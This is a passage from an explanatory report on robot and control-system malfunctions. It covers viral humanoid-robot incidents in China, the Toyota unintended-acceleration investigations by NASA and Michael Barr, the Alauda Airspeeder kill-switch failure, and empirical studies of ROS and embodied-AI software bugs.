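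The same paper describes a Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, that stopped responding to its operator's cues halfway through a spelling competition in Washington. The robot was on stage, and the operator was cueing its lines and movements by hand, which had worked in rehearsal. A reset did not help, and the staff wheeled the robot away. The paper does not give a cause.

Porfirio also steered a Pepper across a stage about a metre high at a fundraising event. The team worried that the robot would roll off the edge if it lost its wireless connection, so they had a raised lip added to the stage and wrote software to stop the wheels when a sensor detected the lip. The robot never needed this safeguard. Preparation, including rehearsals, took about ten hours for four and a half minutes on stage. A lost wireless connection is also the reported cause of the best-known malfunction of 2026.

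### Two videos from Beijing

By 20 August 2026, the day after the World Robot Conference opened in Beijing, a video from the conference was circulating that shows a humanoid robot lying on its back and flinging its arms and legs about while several people try to restrain it. The Indian broadcaster NDTV wrote that the robot fell after its remote-control connection "reportedly failed", and that its operators appeared to struggle to switch it off. NDTV didn't name the robot's maker or say who reported the lost connection, but its article embeds a post in which Mario Nawfal, a commentator on X, makes the same claim. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti credits its account to a video report by Cnwest, a Chinese news portal.

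The video shows a robot on the floor, its limbs moving hard as people try to hold it. It can't show whether the radio link failed, whether that happened before the fall, or whether anyone pressed a stop button.

A lost link could explain why the staff couldn't stop the robot from a distance, but not why it fell over or why its limbs kept moving. A robot like Unitree's G1 balances by itself, and its walking commands normally expire after a second, so it should stop and stay on its feet if the handset fails.

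Several defects could explain the movement. The robot may have kept following an order that had no expiry time, or its controller may have kept correcting for a false tilt reading. It may also have been trying to get up. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported that a G1 injured a man in February 2026 by hitting him in the face, and that robot may have been trying to get up too. The events could also have happened in the reverse of the reported order. If the robot's main computer crashed first, the handset would lose contact with it, and the operator could easily mistake this for a broken radio link.

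The robot may have had an off switch that nobody could reach, though some viewers concluded that it had none. A button on its back would have been underneath it, and anyone reaching for a switch on its chest would have had to get past the arms. The video doesn't show whether the robot kept moving despite a stop command or whether the staff had no working way to send one, in which case it was acting without a command.

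The other Beijing video shows a humanoid on a test run. According to the Italian news agency Adnkronos, it picks up too much speed, cannot stop or turn, crashes into a protective barrier and falls backwards with sparks coming from its waist. Williams (2026), in *Humanoid robot loses control during the race*, describes the same sparks under a headline about the robot exploding.

The video shows that the robot did not stop, which is different from showing that it could not. Suppose a humanoid is running at 5 metres per second and can slow down by 2.5 metres per second every second without toppling over. Its stopping distance, even if the order arrives instantly, is:

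(5 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 2.5 m/s²) = 5 m

If the operator pressed stop when the robot was 4 metres from the barrier, the robot would hit the barrier even while obeying the command. If the operator pressed stop much earlier and the robot kept accelerating, it did not obey. If a planner was choosing the speed and direction, the operator may not have given any command. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the time of each command and the robot's speed at that moment.

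Even the setting is uncertain. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) covers both the thrashing and the crash, and places them during preparations for the conference and the World Humanoid Robot Games. NDTV reports that the thrashing happened during a demonstration at the conference itself. Another entry in the monitor, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), covers an earlier incident in which a tethered Unitree H1 thrashed.

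### The kick in Shaoxing

In September 2026, news sites around the world carried footage of a humanoid robot kicking a device out of a technician's hand at a laboratory in Shaoxing, in China's Zhejiang province. The laboratory's security camera filmed the kick just after a movement test began, according to HuffPost Greece. The technician dodged a second kick and was unhurt, according to *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster RT. Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina* reports that the robot was running through preset movements and bowed right after the kick. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that the robot was supposed to mimic human movements.

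The four reports disagree about the device, the robot and the cause.

| Report | Device kicked | Robot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT en Español | Remote control | Maker not named | Control feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor, according to unnamed developers |
| HuffPost Greece | Mobile phone | Unitree | None |
| ChinaTechNews | Remote control | Developed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | An apparent malfunction |
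| Libero | Remote control | A prototype | A wrong response to a command, a balancing error or a mapping glitch |

Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. Unitree's G1 takes motion commands from a phone app, so a phone could have been the remote control. Researchers at an academy can also buy a Unitree robot and write their own software for it. RT en Español gives the date as 7 September, but the social media post embedded in its article has the same date, so that may be the day someone uploaded the footage.

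The cause of the kick is unknown. RT en Español attributes its explanation to "developers" without naming a person, a company or a laboratory, and none of the other three reports confirms it. The explanation also offers two alternatives that call for different repairs, whereas a team that had read the robot's logs would probably know whether the sensor was out of calibration. Libero gives three other explanations.

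The robot's movement is weak evidence that it was running a stored routine. If Libero describes it correctly, the robot kicked and then bowed, as martial artists do at the end of a bout. A false sensor reading tends to make a robot stumble or push against something, and is unlikely to produce a clean kick followed by a bow. A bad reading could still have made the robot drift or turn during the routine, so that a kick meant for empty space reached the technician.

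The footage alone doesn't show whether the robot disobeyed, because we can't see what the technician selected on the device in his hand. If he started that routine while standing too close, the robot obeyed him and did damage, but if he selected a different movement, or none, it made a movement he hadn't commanded.

In a similar incident in December 2025, a man in a motion-capture suit was making a Unitree robot copy his shadowboxing when it kicked him in the groin. Mugglehead's *Martial arts tech fail* attributes the kick to a delay in the robot's reactions. The robot was repeating the man's movements slightly late, and some delay is unavoidable when a machine copies a person. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) presents the kick as an example of the risk of robots malfunctioning, although on Mugglehead's account the robot was doing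 what the man had set it up to do.

### Children struck at shows

At a show in Shaanxi province on 21 March 2026, a Unitree robot approached the audience swinging its arms and hit a young boy in the face as it spun round, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) appears to describe the same incident and places it in a shopping mall. The entry treats the incident as a malfunction in which the robot failed to detect the child and continued its dance.

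Neither account gives evidence that the robot had a working system for detecting people, although "failed to detect" suggests that it had one which missed the boy. A robot that plays back a stored dance without checking its surroundings will hit anyone within reach of its arms, even when its software works as written. On the available evidence, the robot was probably obeying correctly when it hurt the boy.

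The same is probably true of the kick in Xinjiang that June. A humanoid in a clown wig was performing martial-arts moves at an amusement venue when it kicked a boy in the stomach. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, dates the kick to 1 June and lists the Urumqi Botanical Garden Amusement Park as the alleged operator and Unitree as an alleged developer. Its summary says the robot was likely a G1 and that children were standing nearby without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. Ta Nea puts a G1's weight at about 32 kilograms and its joint torque at more than 100 newton-metres, so a kick from one can do real damage.

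People who shared the video described a robot that had "gone rogue". The opposite claim has no better support. A line under the headline of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) states that engineers considered the robot to be functioning "as intended", but the article does not name or quote any engineer. The claim may well be true, since a spinning kick is an ordinary part of a martial-arts routine. Confirming it would require comparing the kick with the stored routine and finding out whether and when an operator triggered it. If the operator had selected a wave and the robot kicked instead, that would be a malfunction.

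A more serious injury happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. A Unitree humanoid giving a martial-arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The family settled with the museum's operator, but a settlement doesn't necessarily require anyone to find out why the robot hit her.

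If these robots were performing as programmed, a barrier would have protected the children better than any bug fix. Mint describes another performance in Xinjiang, at a sports day, where children ran onto the field to join a robot during its martial-arts routine. Organisers therefore can't rely on spectators to stay in their assigned area.

### The limits of viral video

A video shows the robot's movements from one side and often starts after the trouble has begun. An engineer would want the robot's logs, which can show the last order the robot received, the mode it was in, its sensor readings and the torque it sent to each joint. Porfirio's team had sensor logs from a defect that kept recurring, and still needed days to find it. A journalist with twenty seconds of footage of a single event has no realistic chance of finding the defect.

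Videos also don't show how often robots fail. The conference in Beijing had more than 300 exhibitors and over 3,000 products, and the World Humanoid Robot Games, which began the same week, had 2,056 robots, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Nobody has published how many hours these machines ran or how many malfunctioned.

If the 2,056 robots ran for 10 hours each, or about 20,000 hours in total, and both filmed malfunctions happened among them, the rate was one malfunction per 10,000 hours. If the cameras recorded only one malfunction in ten, the same footage would imply 20 malfunctions, or one per 1,000 hours.

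Some malfunctions are also more likely to be filmed than others. People film humanoids because they are new and move like people, and they share the footage when something dramatic happens. Nearly every incident in the news reports above involves a humanoid, although other consumer robots vastly outsell them. An owner whose robot vacuum ignores its stop button for ten seconds is unlikely to post a video. The Nao's waving arms would not have made a dramatic video either. News reports are therefore a poor guide to which robots fail most often and which defects are most common.

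Guesses also come to be reported as causes as a story spreads. Nawfal wrote that the Beijing robot's remote had "reportedly died". Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* cites unnamed reports that a communication failure made the robot behave unpredictably. *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục*, in the Vietnamese provincial newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, states as fact that the lost connection paralysed the balance system. This is the most detailed of the three accounts and would be the most useful to an engineer if true, but it cites no one who could know the cause.

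Other stated causes have the same weakness. At a university sports event in Xi'an in 2026, a dancing humanoid unexpectedly hugged a student. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes this to interference from drone signals. Interference can block or delay an order, but it is hard to see how it could cause a hug that wasn't already in the robot's program. When an H1 lunged at a visitor who had held out a hand at a festival in Tianjin, the explanation was a programming or sensor error, according to OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), but that description covers most of what can go wrong in a robot.

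Incident databases inherit these problems. According to the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), its monitor collects incidents from mainstream media every day. The entries label both the summary and the reasoning for the classification "AI generated", and carry a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views. The entry on the Beijing robots attributes the events to "technical failures", which adds nothing to the press reports. The AI Incident Database is more careful. It names an editor for the Xinjiang case and marks the maker and the operator as "alleged". It lists five reports of that case, but they count as only one source if they all rest on the same video.

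These databases are still useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of harm occur. The injuries to children, for example, suggest that organisers keep letting audiences stand within reach of a moving robot. But the number of entries labelled "malfunction" is a poor estimate of how often robot software fails, because it mostly reflects how journalists and an AI summariser use the word.

The makers could settle many of these questions, but none appears to have published a technical explanation for either Beijing malfunction or the Shaoxing kick. In October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at the company's partner event in Hangzhou. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reported three days later that Unitree had not commented publicly or replied to the newspaper's questions. A silent company is not necessarily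 hiding a defect, since its engineers may still be analyzing the failure. But for incidents involving a G1, Unitree's fault records may already contain the answer.

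## Investigations: how engineers trace a failure to its cause

An engineer who has the robot and its records can trace a single command from the button to the motors and find where it failed. The first few minutes after a failure are important because restarting the robot can erase the best evidence.

### Securing the robot and its memory

The engineer first makes the robot safe. If the design allows it, the engineer cuts power to the motors and leaves the computers running, because switching everything off clears the working memory, which holds the latest orders, the active mode and any corrupted value that caused the failure. If the robot has a single power switch, the engineer has to turn everything off and lose that data, because people's safety comes first.

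Next, the engineer copies data that could soon be lost, starting with working memory, though usually only the maker has the tools to read it. The logs follow, because many robots overwrite their oldest entries with new ones. The engineer also notes the software version, settings, battery level and temperature, and takes the robot off the network so that an automatic update can't replace the faulty software before anyone examines it. An owner can help by filming the robot and the app's screen, writing down the time and, once the robot is safe, not restarting it.

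### An invented case: the mower that drove on

In this invented example, a robot mower was cutting along the edge of a lawn at 0.4 metres a second when its owner pressed stop on the handset. The mower kept going for three and a half seconds, about 1.4 metres, before it halted. This had happened once before, but the button worked whenever the owner tested it. The manufacturer's engineer received the mower and the handset with their logs intact.

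The two devices have separate clocks, which disagree. To align them, the engineer looks for an earlier message that got a prompt reply. By its own clock, the handset sent the message at time t1 and received the reply at t4. By the mower's clock, the mower received the message at t2 and replied at t3. If the radio trip takes equally long in both directions, the mower's clock is ahead by:

((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) ÷ 2

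In the logs, t1 = 0.000, t2 = 2.420, t3 = 2.430 and t4 = 0.050 seconds, so the difference is (2.420 + 2.380) ÷ 2 = 2.4 seconds. The engineer adds 2.4 seconds to every handset time. Without this correction, a stop message that arrived in 20 milliseconds would seem to have taken more than two seconds, and the engineer would probably blame the radio.

The engineer can now merge the logs and rebuild the sequence of commands and movements:

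```
time (s)  recorded by    entry
 8.300    planner        boundary mode on
10.000    handset        STOP pressed, message 881 sent
10.020    radio          message 881 received, checksum correct
10.021    arbitration    handset asks 0.00 m/s, planner asks 0.40 m/s
10.021    arbitration    planner selected
10.030    motor driver   ordered 0.40 m/s, wheel sensor 0.40 m/s
13.500    planner        end of boundary, asks 0.00 m/s
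13.510    motor driver   ordered 0.00 m/s, wheel sensor 0.40 m/s
13.700    motor driver   ordered 0.00 m/s, wheel sensor 0.00 m/s
```

Before settling on an explanation, the engineer lists the possible causes and works out what traces each would have left in the log. The three causes below would have looked the same to the owner.

| Cause | Radio | Arbitration | Motor driver while the mower drove on |
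|---|---|---|---|
| Lost radio message | No record of message 881 | Only the planner's request | Ordered 0.40, measured 0.40 |
| Arbitration error | Message 881 received | Both requests, planner selected | Ordered 0.40, measured 0.40 |
| Failed motor driver | Message 881 received | Both requests, handset selected | Ordered 0.00, measured 0.40 |

The log is consistent with the arbitration error. Its last two lines are also evidence against a failed motor driver, because the wheels stopped within 0.2 seconds of a command to stop. A faulty program can write false log entries, so the engineer gives extra weight to the wheel sensor, which measures the motion directly.

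To find out why the arbitration program chose the planner, the engineer replays the recorded messages through the same software on a desktop computer, and the program chooses the planner again. A simulation can repeat the event thousands of times, but it leaves out radio delays, heat and the load on the motors. The engineer therefore repeats the test on the real mower, with the blade removed and the wheels off the ground.

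With the previous software version, the robot stops correctly when it receives the same messages. Sixteen changes separate the two versions. The engineer builds and tests a version with only the first eight changes to find which half contains the faulty one, then repeats the process on that half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so four tests are enough. This works if a single change causes the failure. If two changes cause it only together, the engineer has to test combinations.

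The search ends at a change that gave the planner top priority in boundary mode. A developer had made the change so that a careless push of the joystick couldn't steer the mower into a pond. But the handset's stop order had the same priority as its steering orders, so the planner overrode that too.

To confirm the cause, the engineer removes only that change and replays the event, and the mower stops. The engineer then restores the change, and the mower drives on again. Restoring the change is necessary because an intermittent fault might have been absent from the first replay by chance. The final correction gives stop orders priority over the planner in every mode but leaves steering orders below it, so the mower is still protected from the pond.

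### Faults that will not reappear

The owner's tests kept succeeding because she pressed the button in the middle of the lawn. Suppose the mower spends 2 per cent of its time in boundary mode and a technician presses stop at 50 random moments. The chance that all 50 tests succeed is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent. The technician would need 149 presses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the fault also required a low battery, which the mower has a tenth of the time, that number would rise to about 1,500.

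Failing to reproduce a fault means little without an estimate of how likely the test was to trigger it. A technician who knows about boundary mode can produce the failure on the first try, so if it doesn't appear in a hundred tries after a repair, that is good evidence the repair worked. Random testing gives much weaker evidence. A fault may also fail to reappear because the workshop lacks the heat or radio interference that triggered it, because a restart cleared the corrupted value, or because measuring equipment changed the program's timing enough to hide a timing error.

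Reproducing a failure proves that a cause can produce the behaviour, but linking that cause to a particular event requires records from the event, which the mower's log provides. Nobody had such a log in the best documented dispute over whether software overrode an operator.

### What NASA found in Toyota's throttle

That dispute concerns a car, but it is useful here because the car's software linked the operator's control to a motor. Starting with the 2002 model, the Toyota Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve, which controls the engine's power by letting in air. Sensors measured the pedal's position, a computer calculated how far to open the throttle, and an electric motor moved it. Drivers of Toyotas and other cars reported unintended acceleration.

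The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA engineers whether electronics could be causing unintended acceleration in Toyotas. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the regulator received 426,911 complaints about all makes from 2000 to 2010, of which 9,698 described unintended acceleration. The typical event lasted seconds to minutes, left no fault code or physical trace, and did not recur. NASA's team found no Toyota that naturally and repeatedly produced a large throttle opening.

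The engineers therefore assumed that a flaw existed and searched the design for it, concentrating on the 2005 Camry. They sorted possible causes into "fishbone" diagrams, which branch from a failure to its potential sources. NASA's appendix, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, has separate diagrams for the throttle, pedal, cruise control and idle speed. The team first ran exploratory tests to learn how the system worked, then formal tests of specific failures.

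The engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code with tools that check for coding errors, trace the possible orders in which programs can interact and calculate the longest time a task can take. They also tested six cars whose owners had complained, and exposed them to electromagnetic fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened.

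The team did find a hardware fault in one pedal, where a tin whisker, a hair-like growth of metal, had connected the outputs of two position sensors. Under some conditions, a car with this fault responded jerkily to the pedal and could reach full throttle without setting a new fault code. In every test, the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal, so the fault does not explain a car that accelerates with no foot on the pedal.

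NASA identified two ways in which the electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. The first required two specific electrical faults in the pedal sensors, in a particular order. Such faults should usually have left fault codes in some cars, but the warranty records showed no sign of them. The second was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system missed. The team looked for a path through the software that would cause this and found none.

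Three further findings strengthen NASA's case. Complaints rose when the news covered unintended acceleration, but did not consistently rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. The team found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes. NHTSA showed that a Camry travelling at up to 30 miles an hour could slow down with its throttle open to 35 degrees, even after pumping the pedal had used up the brakes' vacuum assistance. This took 112 pounds (about 50 kilograms) of force on the pedal. A software fault would therefore have to open the throttle, keep it open, leave no diagnostic code and occur when the driver could not or did not brake hard enough.

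The team judged the electronics an unlikely cause of the large throttle openings, but wrote that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". The software study lasted four months and did not cover faults in timing margins. The team could not monitor responses inside the engine computer, and neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could capture the state of the software before an event.

NASA's figures show that ordinary testing could have revealed little about unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles. Toyota had reported about 35 million miles of system testing, while unintended acceleration was reported about once every 1.4 billion miles.

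35 million ÷ 1.4 billion = 0.025

Even if a software fault had caused every reported event, the chance of seeing one in 35 million miles of ordinary driving would have been about one in 40. If drivers reported only a tenth of the events, the chance would still be little more than one in five. Deliberate tests can be much harsher than ordinary driving, so they provide stronger evidence, but only about the faults they would trigger.

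Others summarised the result more firmly. The US Department of Transportation quoted the team's co-leader, Michael Kirsch, as saying that NASA had found no evidence that electronics caused large unintended accelerations, which is accurate. A Toyota executive told WardsAuto that the system's design and testing ensured that real-world uncommanded acceleration "cannot occur". The *Toyota Quality Report*, by a panel reviewing the company's quality, stated that testing had revealed no software errors that could have caused such acceleration. NASA's finding was weaker than Toyota's claim, because NASA had looked for such errors and not found them. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that had long criticised Toyota, wrote that NHTSA made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

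### What Barr told the jury

Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, explains in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that lawyers for people suing Toyota hired him after the NASA report came out. He and his colleagues had access to the code for about 18 months. He presented the results in October 2013 in an Oklahoma trial known as *Bookout*. According to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), it was the first of several hundred such cases in which a jury heard extensive testimony from embedded software experts.

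*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for Barr's testimony, describes an engine computer with 24 tasks, small programs that should all be active while the engine runs. One of them, which the court called Task X, read the pedal and stored a throttle command in memory. A separate motor control task read this command and moved the throttle.

The operating system kept a list in memory of the tasks it had to run. If a single bit in that list flipped from one to zero, a task could stop running, which Barr called task death. If Task X died, the stored throttle command would no longer change with the pedal, but the motor control task would keep applying it. The throttle could stick, or open further if another error changed the stored number. Most of the protective functions could not help because they also ran inside Task X. A robot would fail in a similar way if its control program froze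 with the motors still on.

The car's watchdog did not detect the failure either. Barr told the jury that its design could never detect the death of most tasks. NASA and Barr disagree about how it worked. NASA's report states that the lowest-priority task had to keep resetting the timer, while Barr's slides state that a clock-driven routine reset it. Outsiders can't easily check who is right because Toyota's code is confidential.

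Barr also challenged facts NASA had relied on. The NASA report describes hardware that corrects single flipped bits in memory, but Barr found that the 2005 Camry's main processor had no such protection. Toyota had told NASA that the stack, a region of working memory, was at most 41 per cent full. Barr calculated 94 per cent, which left about 250 of its 4,096 bytes free, and his figure didn't include the extra space that functions calling themselves can use. An overflow could overwrite neighbouring data, including the list of tasks. Toyota protected many values by storing a second copy, but according to Barr, neither the task list nor the throttle command had one. Barr's group also reviewed the separate monitoring chip's source code, which NASA never received.

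Vehicle tests supported the mechanism. In one, with the cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, the car exceeded 90 after the task died, and no protective function acted for 30 seconds. In the tests Barr listed, 15 of the 24 tasks died undetected at least once. The tasks can die in more than 16 million combinations (2²⁴), so nobody could test them all.

Barr's account is strong because it explains why the complaints had been so hard to investigate. A task can die without warning, leave no fault code and start working again when the driver restarts the car. NASA had described the general possibility of an undetected malfunction in the main processor, and Barr supplied a specific way for it to happen.

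However, the tests show what happens after a task dies, not how often tasks die on the road. Barr also cited more than 80,000 violations of an industry coding standard. These are some evidence of how carefully Toyota wrote the software, but a badly written program can still have worked properly on the day of a crash. In testimony that Barr quoted, a Toyota engineer argued that all software has bugs and that the question is whether a bug is important. In a separate case under Georgia law, Toyota objected that some expert opinions had not been shown to relate to the crash. According to Midpage, the court admitted relevant testimony on coding practices and alternative designs but excluded parts that were irrelevant or unreliable.

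### The crash itself

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when it sped down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout was seriously injured. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists Schwarz's family and Bookout among the plaintiffs, and several Toyota companies and the supplier Aisan Industry as defendants.

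The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). Toyota settled hours later, before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

Barr concluded that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. He cited Schwarz's account of an alert driver using the brakes, a stopping distance too long for a closed throttle, and no sign of a trapped pedal or mechanical fault. He acknowledged that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), a repost of a press report, is less careful and says he "definitively" ruled out that Bookout pressed the wrong pedal.

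The physical evidence is weaker on that point than it looks. Bookout pulled the parking brake, which left a 150-foot skid mark from one rear tyre and a 25-foot mark from the other. Her lawyer said the marks showed that she was braking. They do show that she was trying to stop, but a driver who had mistaken the accelerator for the brake might also pull the parking brake. The long stopping distance suggests an open throttle, which either a software fault or a foot on the accelerator could cause. Schwarz's account is the best evidence for distinguishing the two.

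Barr's explanation also depends on whether the driver was already braking when Task X stopped running. If the driver's foot was off the brake, pressing it later could trigger a check in the monitoring chip that cut the engine's power. In tests where the driver was already braking, even lightly, the check acted only after the driver had fully released the pedal. Barr argued that many drivers who pump the brakes never fully release the pedal. No record shows whether Bookout was braking when the acceleration began, though a driver on an exit ramp may well be braking lightly.

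Engineers could have identified the cause from a short log of the pedals, throttle and task activity. If Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, the log would show the accelerator down and the brake switch off. If the accelerator had been trapped, the log would show both the accelerator down and the brake on. If Task X had died, the log would show the accelerator up, the brake on, the throttle open and no recent activity from the task. But the 2005 Camry's event recorder stored nothing from before a crash.

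The engineering cause of Bookout's crash remains unproven, because NASA did not prove that the software in her car worked properly and Barr did not prove that Task X had died in it. The jury had to decide which account was more likely and whether Toyota had been careless, and it could do that without anyone identifying the failed bit.

Barr's proposed safeguard would suit a consumer robot as well as a car. The monitoring chip already received signals from the brake and the throttle, so it could have restarted the engine computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle failed to close. The equivalent on the invented mower would be a separate circuit that cuts motor power if the wheels are still turning half a second after a stop order.

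### The Airspeeder and its kill switch

The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram remotely piloted aircraft, wasn't a consumer robot either. It had four propellers and was a scale model of a planned racing machine. On 4 July 2019, it stopped responding to its pilot while flying before about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England.

*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reconstructs the flight. Just over a minute after take-off, the pilot was turning the aircraft when it levelled off by itself. A colleague operated the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed until its battery ran down, reaching about 8,000 feet and entering airspace where flights to Gatwick wait to land. It fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

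The levelling-off is consistent with a lost radio link. When the link failed, the flight controller held the throttle at its last value and levelled the aircraft. This could also explain the climb. If an aircraft is tilted at 30 degrees, it needs thrust of 1 ÷ cos 30°, or about 1.15 times its weight, to hold its height. If it then levels off with the same thrust, all of that thrust points upwards, and the extra 15 per cent makes it climb. The software could therefore have worked as designed even though the aircraft flew away.

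The kill switch's design shows that a separate stop can still be unsafe. The switch had its own battery and radio frequency, but it needed both power and a command to cut the supply to the flight controller. If it lost power or the command did not arrive, the motors kept running. A stop that holds the circuit closed only while it receives a signal would cut the supply if the signal were lost. To trigger the switch, the operator's colleague had to type a command into a laptop with a bare transmitter hanging from it by a cable. Communication was one-way, so a lost connection would go unnoticed until somebody needed the switch. The pilot said that the switch had passed its test before the flight, but that test could show only that it worked on the ground at that moment.

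The wreckage was consistent with several explanations. The relay and a battery lead had come off the kill switch's circuit board, and losing either would have disabled the switch. When the investigators reattached them, the switch worked every time. The loose parts are therefore a possible cause, but the test doesn't show whether they came off in the air or on impact. One of the two small batteries that powered the flight controller and the kill switch was also missing. The aircraft couldn't have kept climbing under power without the flight controller's battery, so if the missing battery came off during the climb, it must have been the kill switch's. It may equally have come off in the crash.

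The operator had disconnected the wires to the motor controllers and disposed of the main battery's cells before the AAIB could inspect them. The team had taken the control box from another Airspeeder after a hard landing the day before, so an investigator would want to know whether that landing had loosened anything.

The AAIB found poor workmanship in the control and kill switch assemblies, which failed every class of the electronics standard that a specialist applied to them. Poor soldering could have caused many different failures, but its presence does not show which one occurred. According to *UAV, vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK, 2019*, a summary of the case, the investigation could not establish why the pilot lost control.

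The AAIB could still recommend improvements, because the kill switch had clear weaknesses regardless of what had cut the link. One recommendation, which appears in the Civil Aviation Authority's *RPAS*, was that the regulator require a detailed evaluation of unmanned aircraft that rely on onboard systems to reduce serious risks. The regulator replied that it had updated its method of risk assessment.

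## Bug collections and tests: which defects are common and which can be provoked

An investigator starts from one failure and works back to its cause. To estimate which defects are common, researchers can collect hundreds of bugs that developers have already reported and sort them by cause and effect. They can also run a robot's software under difficult conditions to find out which defects are possible.

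### Bugs between programs

In ROS, the open-source Robot Operating System, a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages over named channels. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines defects that arise between these programs, between software and hardware, or between the robot and its surroundings. Such defects matter for controllability because a stop order has to pass through several programs to reach the motors.

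The team started with 184 active application projects and kept the ten with more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub) and more than 400 closed reports and code changes. The ten include Navigation2, which plans and drives a robot's route; MoveIt2, which moves robot arms; and MAVROS, which connects ROS to drone autopilots. Together, the projects had 1,402 closed items labelled as bugs. The researchers searched these by keyword, read each candidate and found 364 interaction bugs, excluding duplicates, unclear reports and bugs without a published fix. They then studied a random third of these, 121 bugs, more closely.

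Of the 121 bugs, 83 arose inside the software, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 in dealing with the surroundings. The largest single group, 23 bugs, came from nodes that developers had named or connected wrongly. If a range sensor sends its data to a channel called "laser_scan" and the mapping program listens to one called "scan", the mapping program waits for data that never comes. Another 17 bugs involved messages with missing or misread contents, and 12 involved poor synchronisation, where the result depends on which program acts first. In a MAVROS bug, one routine waited for another to finish, but the settings did not let the second routine start until the first was done, so both waited forever.

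Developers had repaired 73 of the 121 bugs with one of 22 recurring fixes and the other 48 individually. They fixed all eight name mismatches by correcting the name, and seven of the 12 synchronisation bugs by adding a mechanism to coordinate the programs. If a mistake recurs in the same form, an automatic check could catch it before release, and Chen and colleagues suggest building such tools.

### Ignored commands and movements that do not end

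The researchers could determine the effect on the robot for 86 of the 121 bugs.

| Effect on the robot | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Ignores or rejects a task | 4 |
| Does something other than what the user commanded | 8 |
| Fails to end an action properly | 7 |
| Fails to start an action | 11 |
| Software crashes | 27 |
| Gives wrong or excessive collision warnings | 4 |
| Misjudges its own state or its surroundings | 16 |
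| Plans badly | 9 |

The first three rows are the closest to a loss of control and account for 19 of the 86 bugs, or 22 per cent. In two of the four task bugs, the robot ignored the task without telling the user. A drone running the Aerostack2 software stopped at its first waypoint instead of flying its whole route. In a Navigation2 bug, a program failed to handle an error, and the robot kept moving at the last speed it had received, an example of an old order that never expires.

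The 22 per cent is a rough figure. The effects of 35 bugs are unknown, so the true share among all 121 could be from 16 per cent, if none of the 35 belongs in these rows, to 45 per cent, if all of them do. The seven failures to end an action include cases where the software should have ended it without a command, so not all of them are ignored stop orders. But an operator would probably also count the 11 failures to start, which would raise the share of the 86 bugs with known effects to 35 per cent.

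Further stop failures can be classified as crashes. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 report in which pressing "cancel" crashed Navigation2's control module, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle. A researcher could reasonably classify this as a crash, but for the person pressing the button, the stop command failed. Timing defects are even harder to count separately. The 12 synchronisation bugs make up 10 per cent of the sample, but they are grouped by cause, so some may already be among the 19.

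### Robots controlled by AI models

In embodied AI, learned models such as language models or control policies help control a physical body. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, collected bugs from 80 such projects. All had public code that could run on a physical robot, and nine were commercial, including projects from Unitree and Nvidia. From 6,813 bug reports and proposed changes and 17,127 recorded code changes, the team kept 885 bugs. Each had a harmful effect, and either the researchers could reproduce it or the reporter had documented it with clear images or video. Six researchers, working in pairs, sorted the bugs into 15 symptoms and 18 causes.

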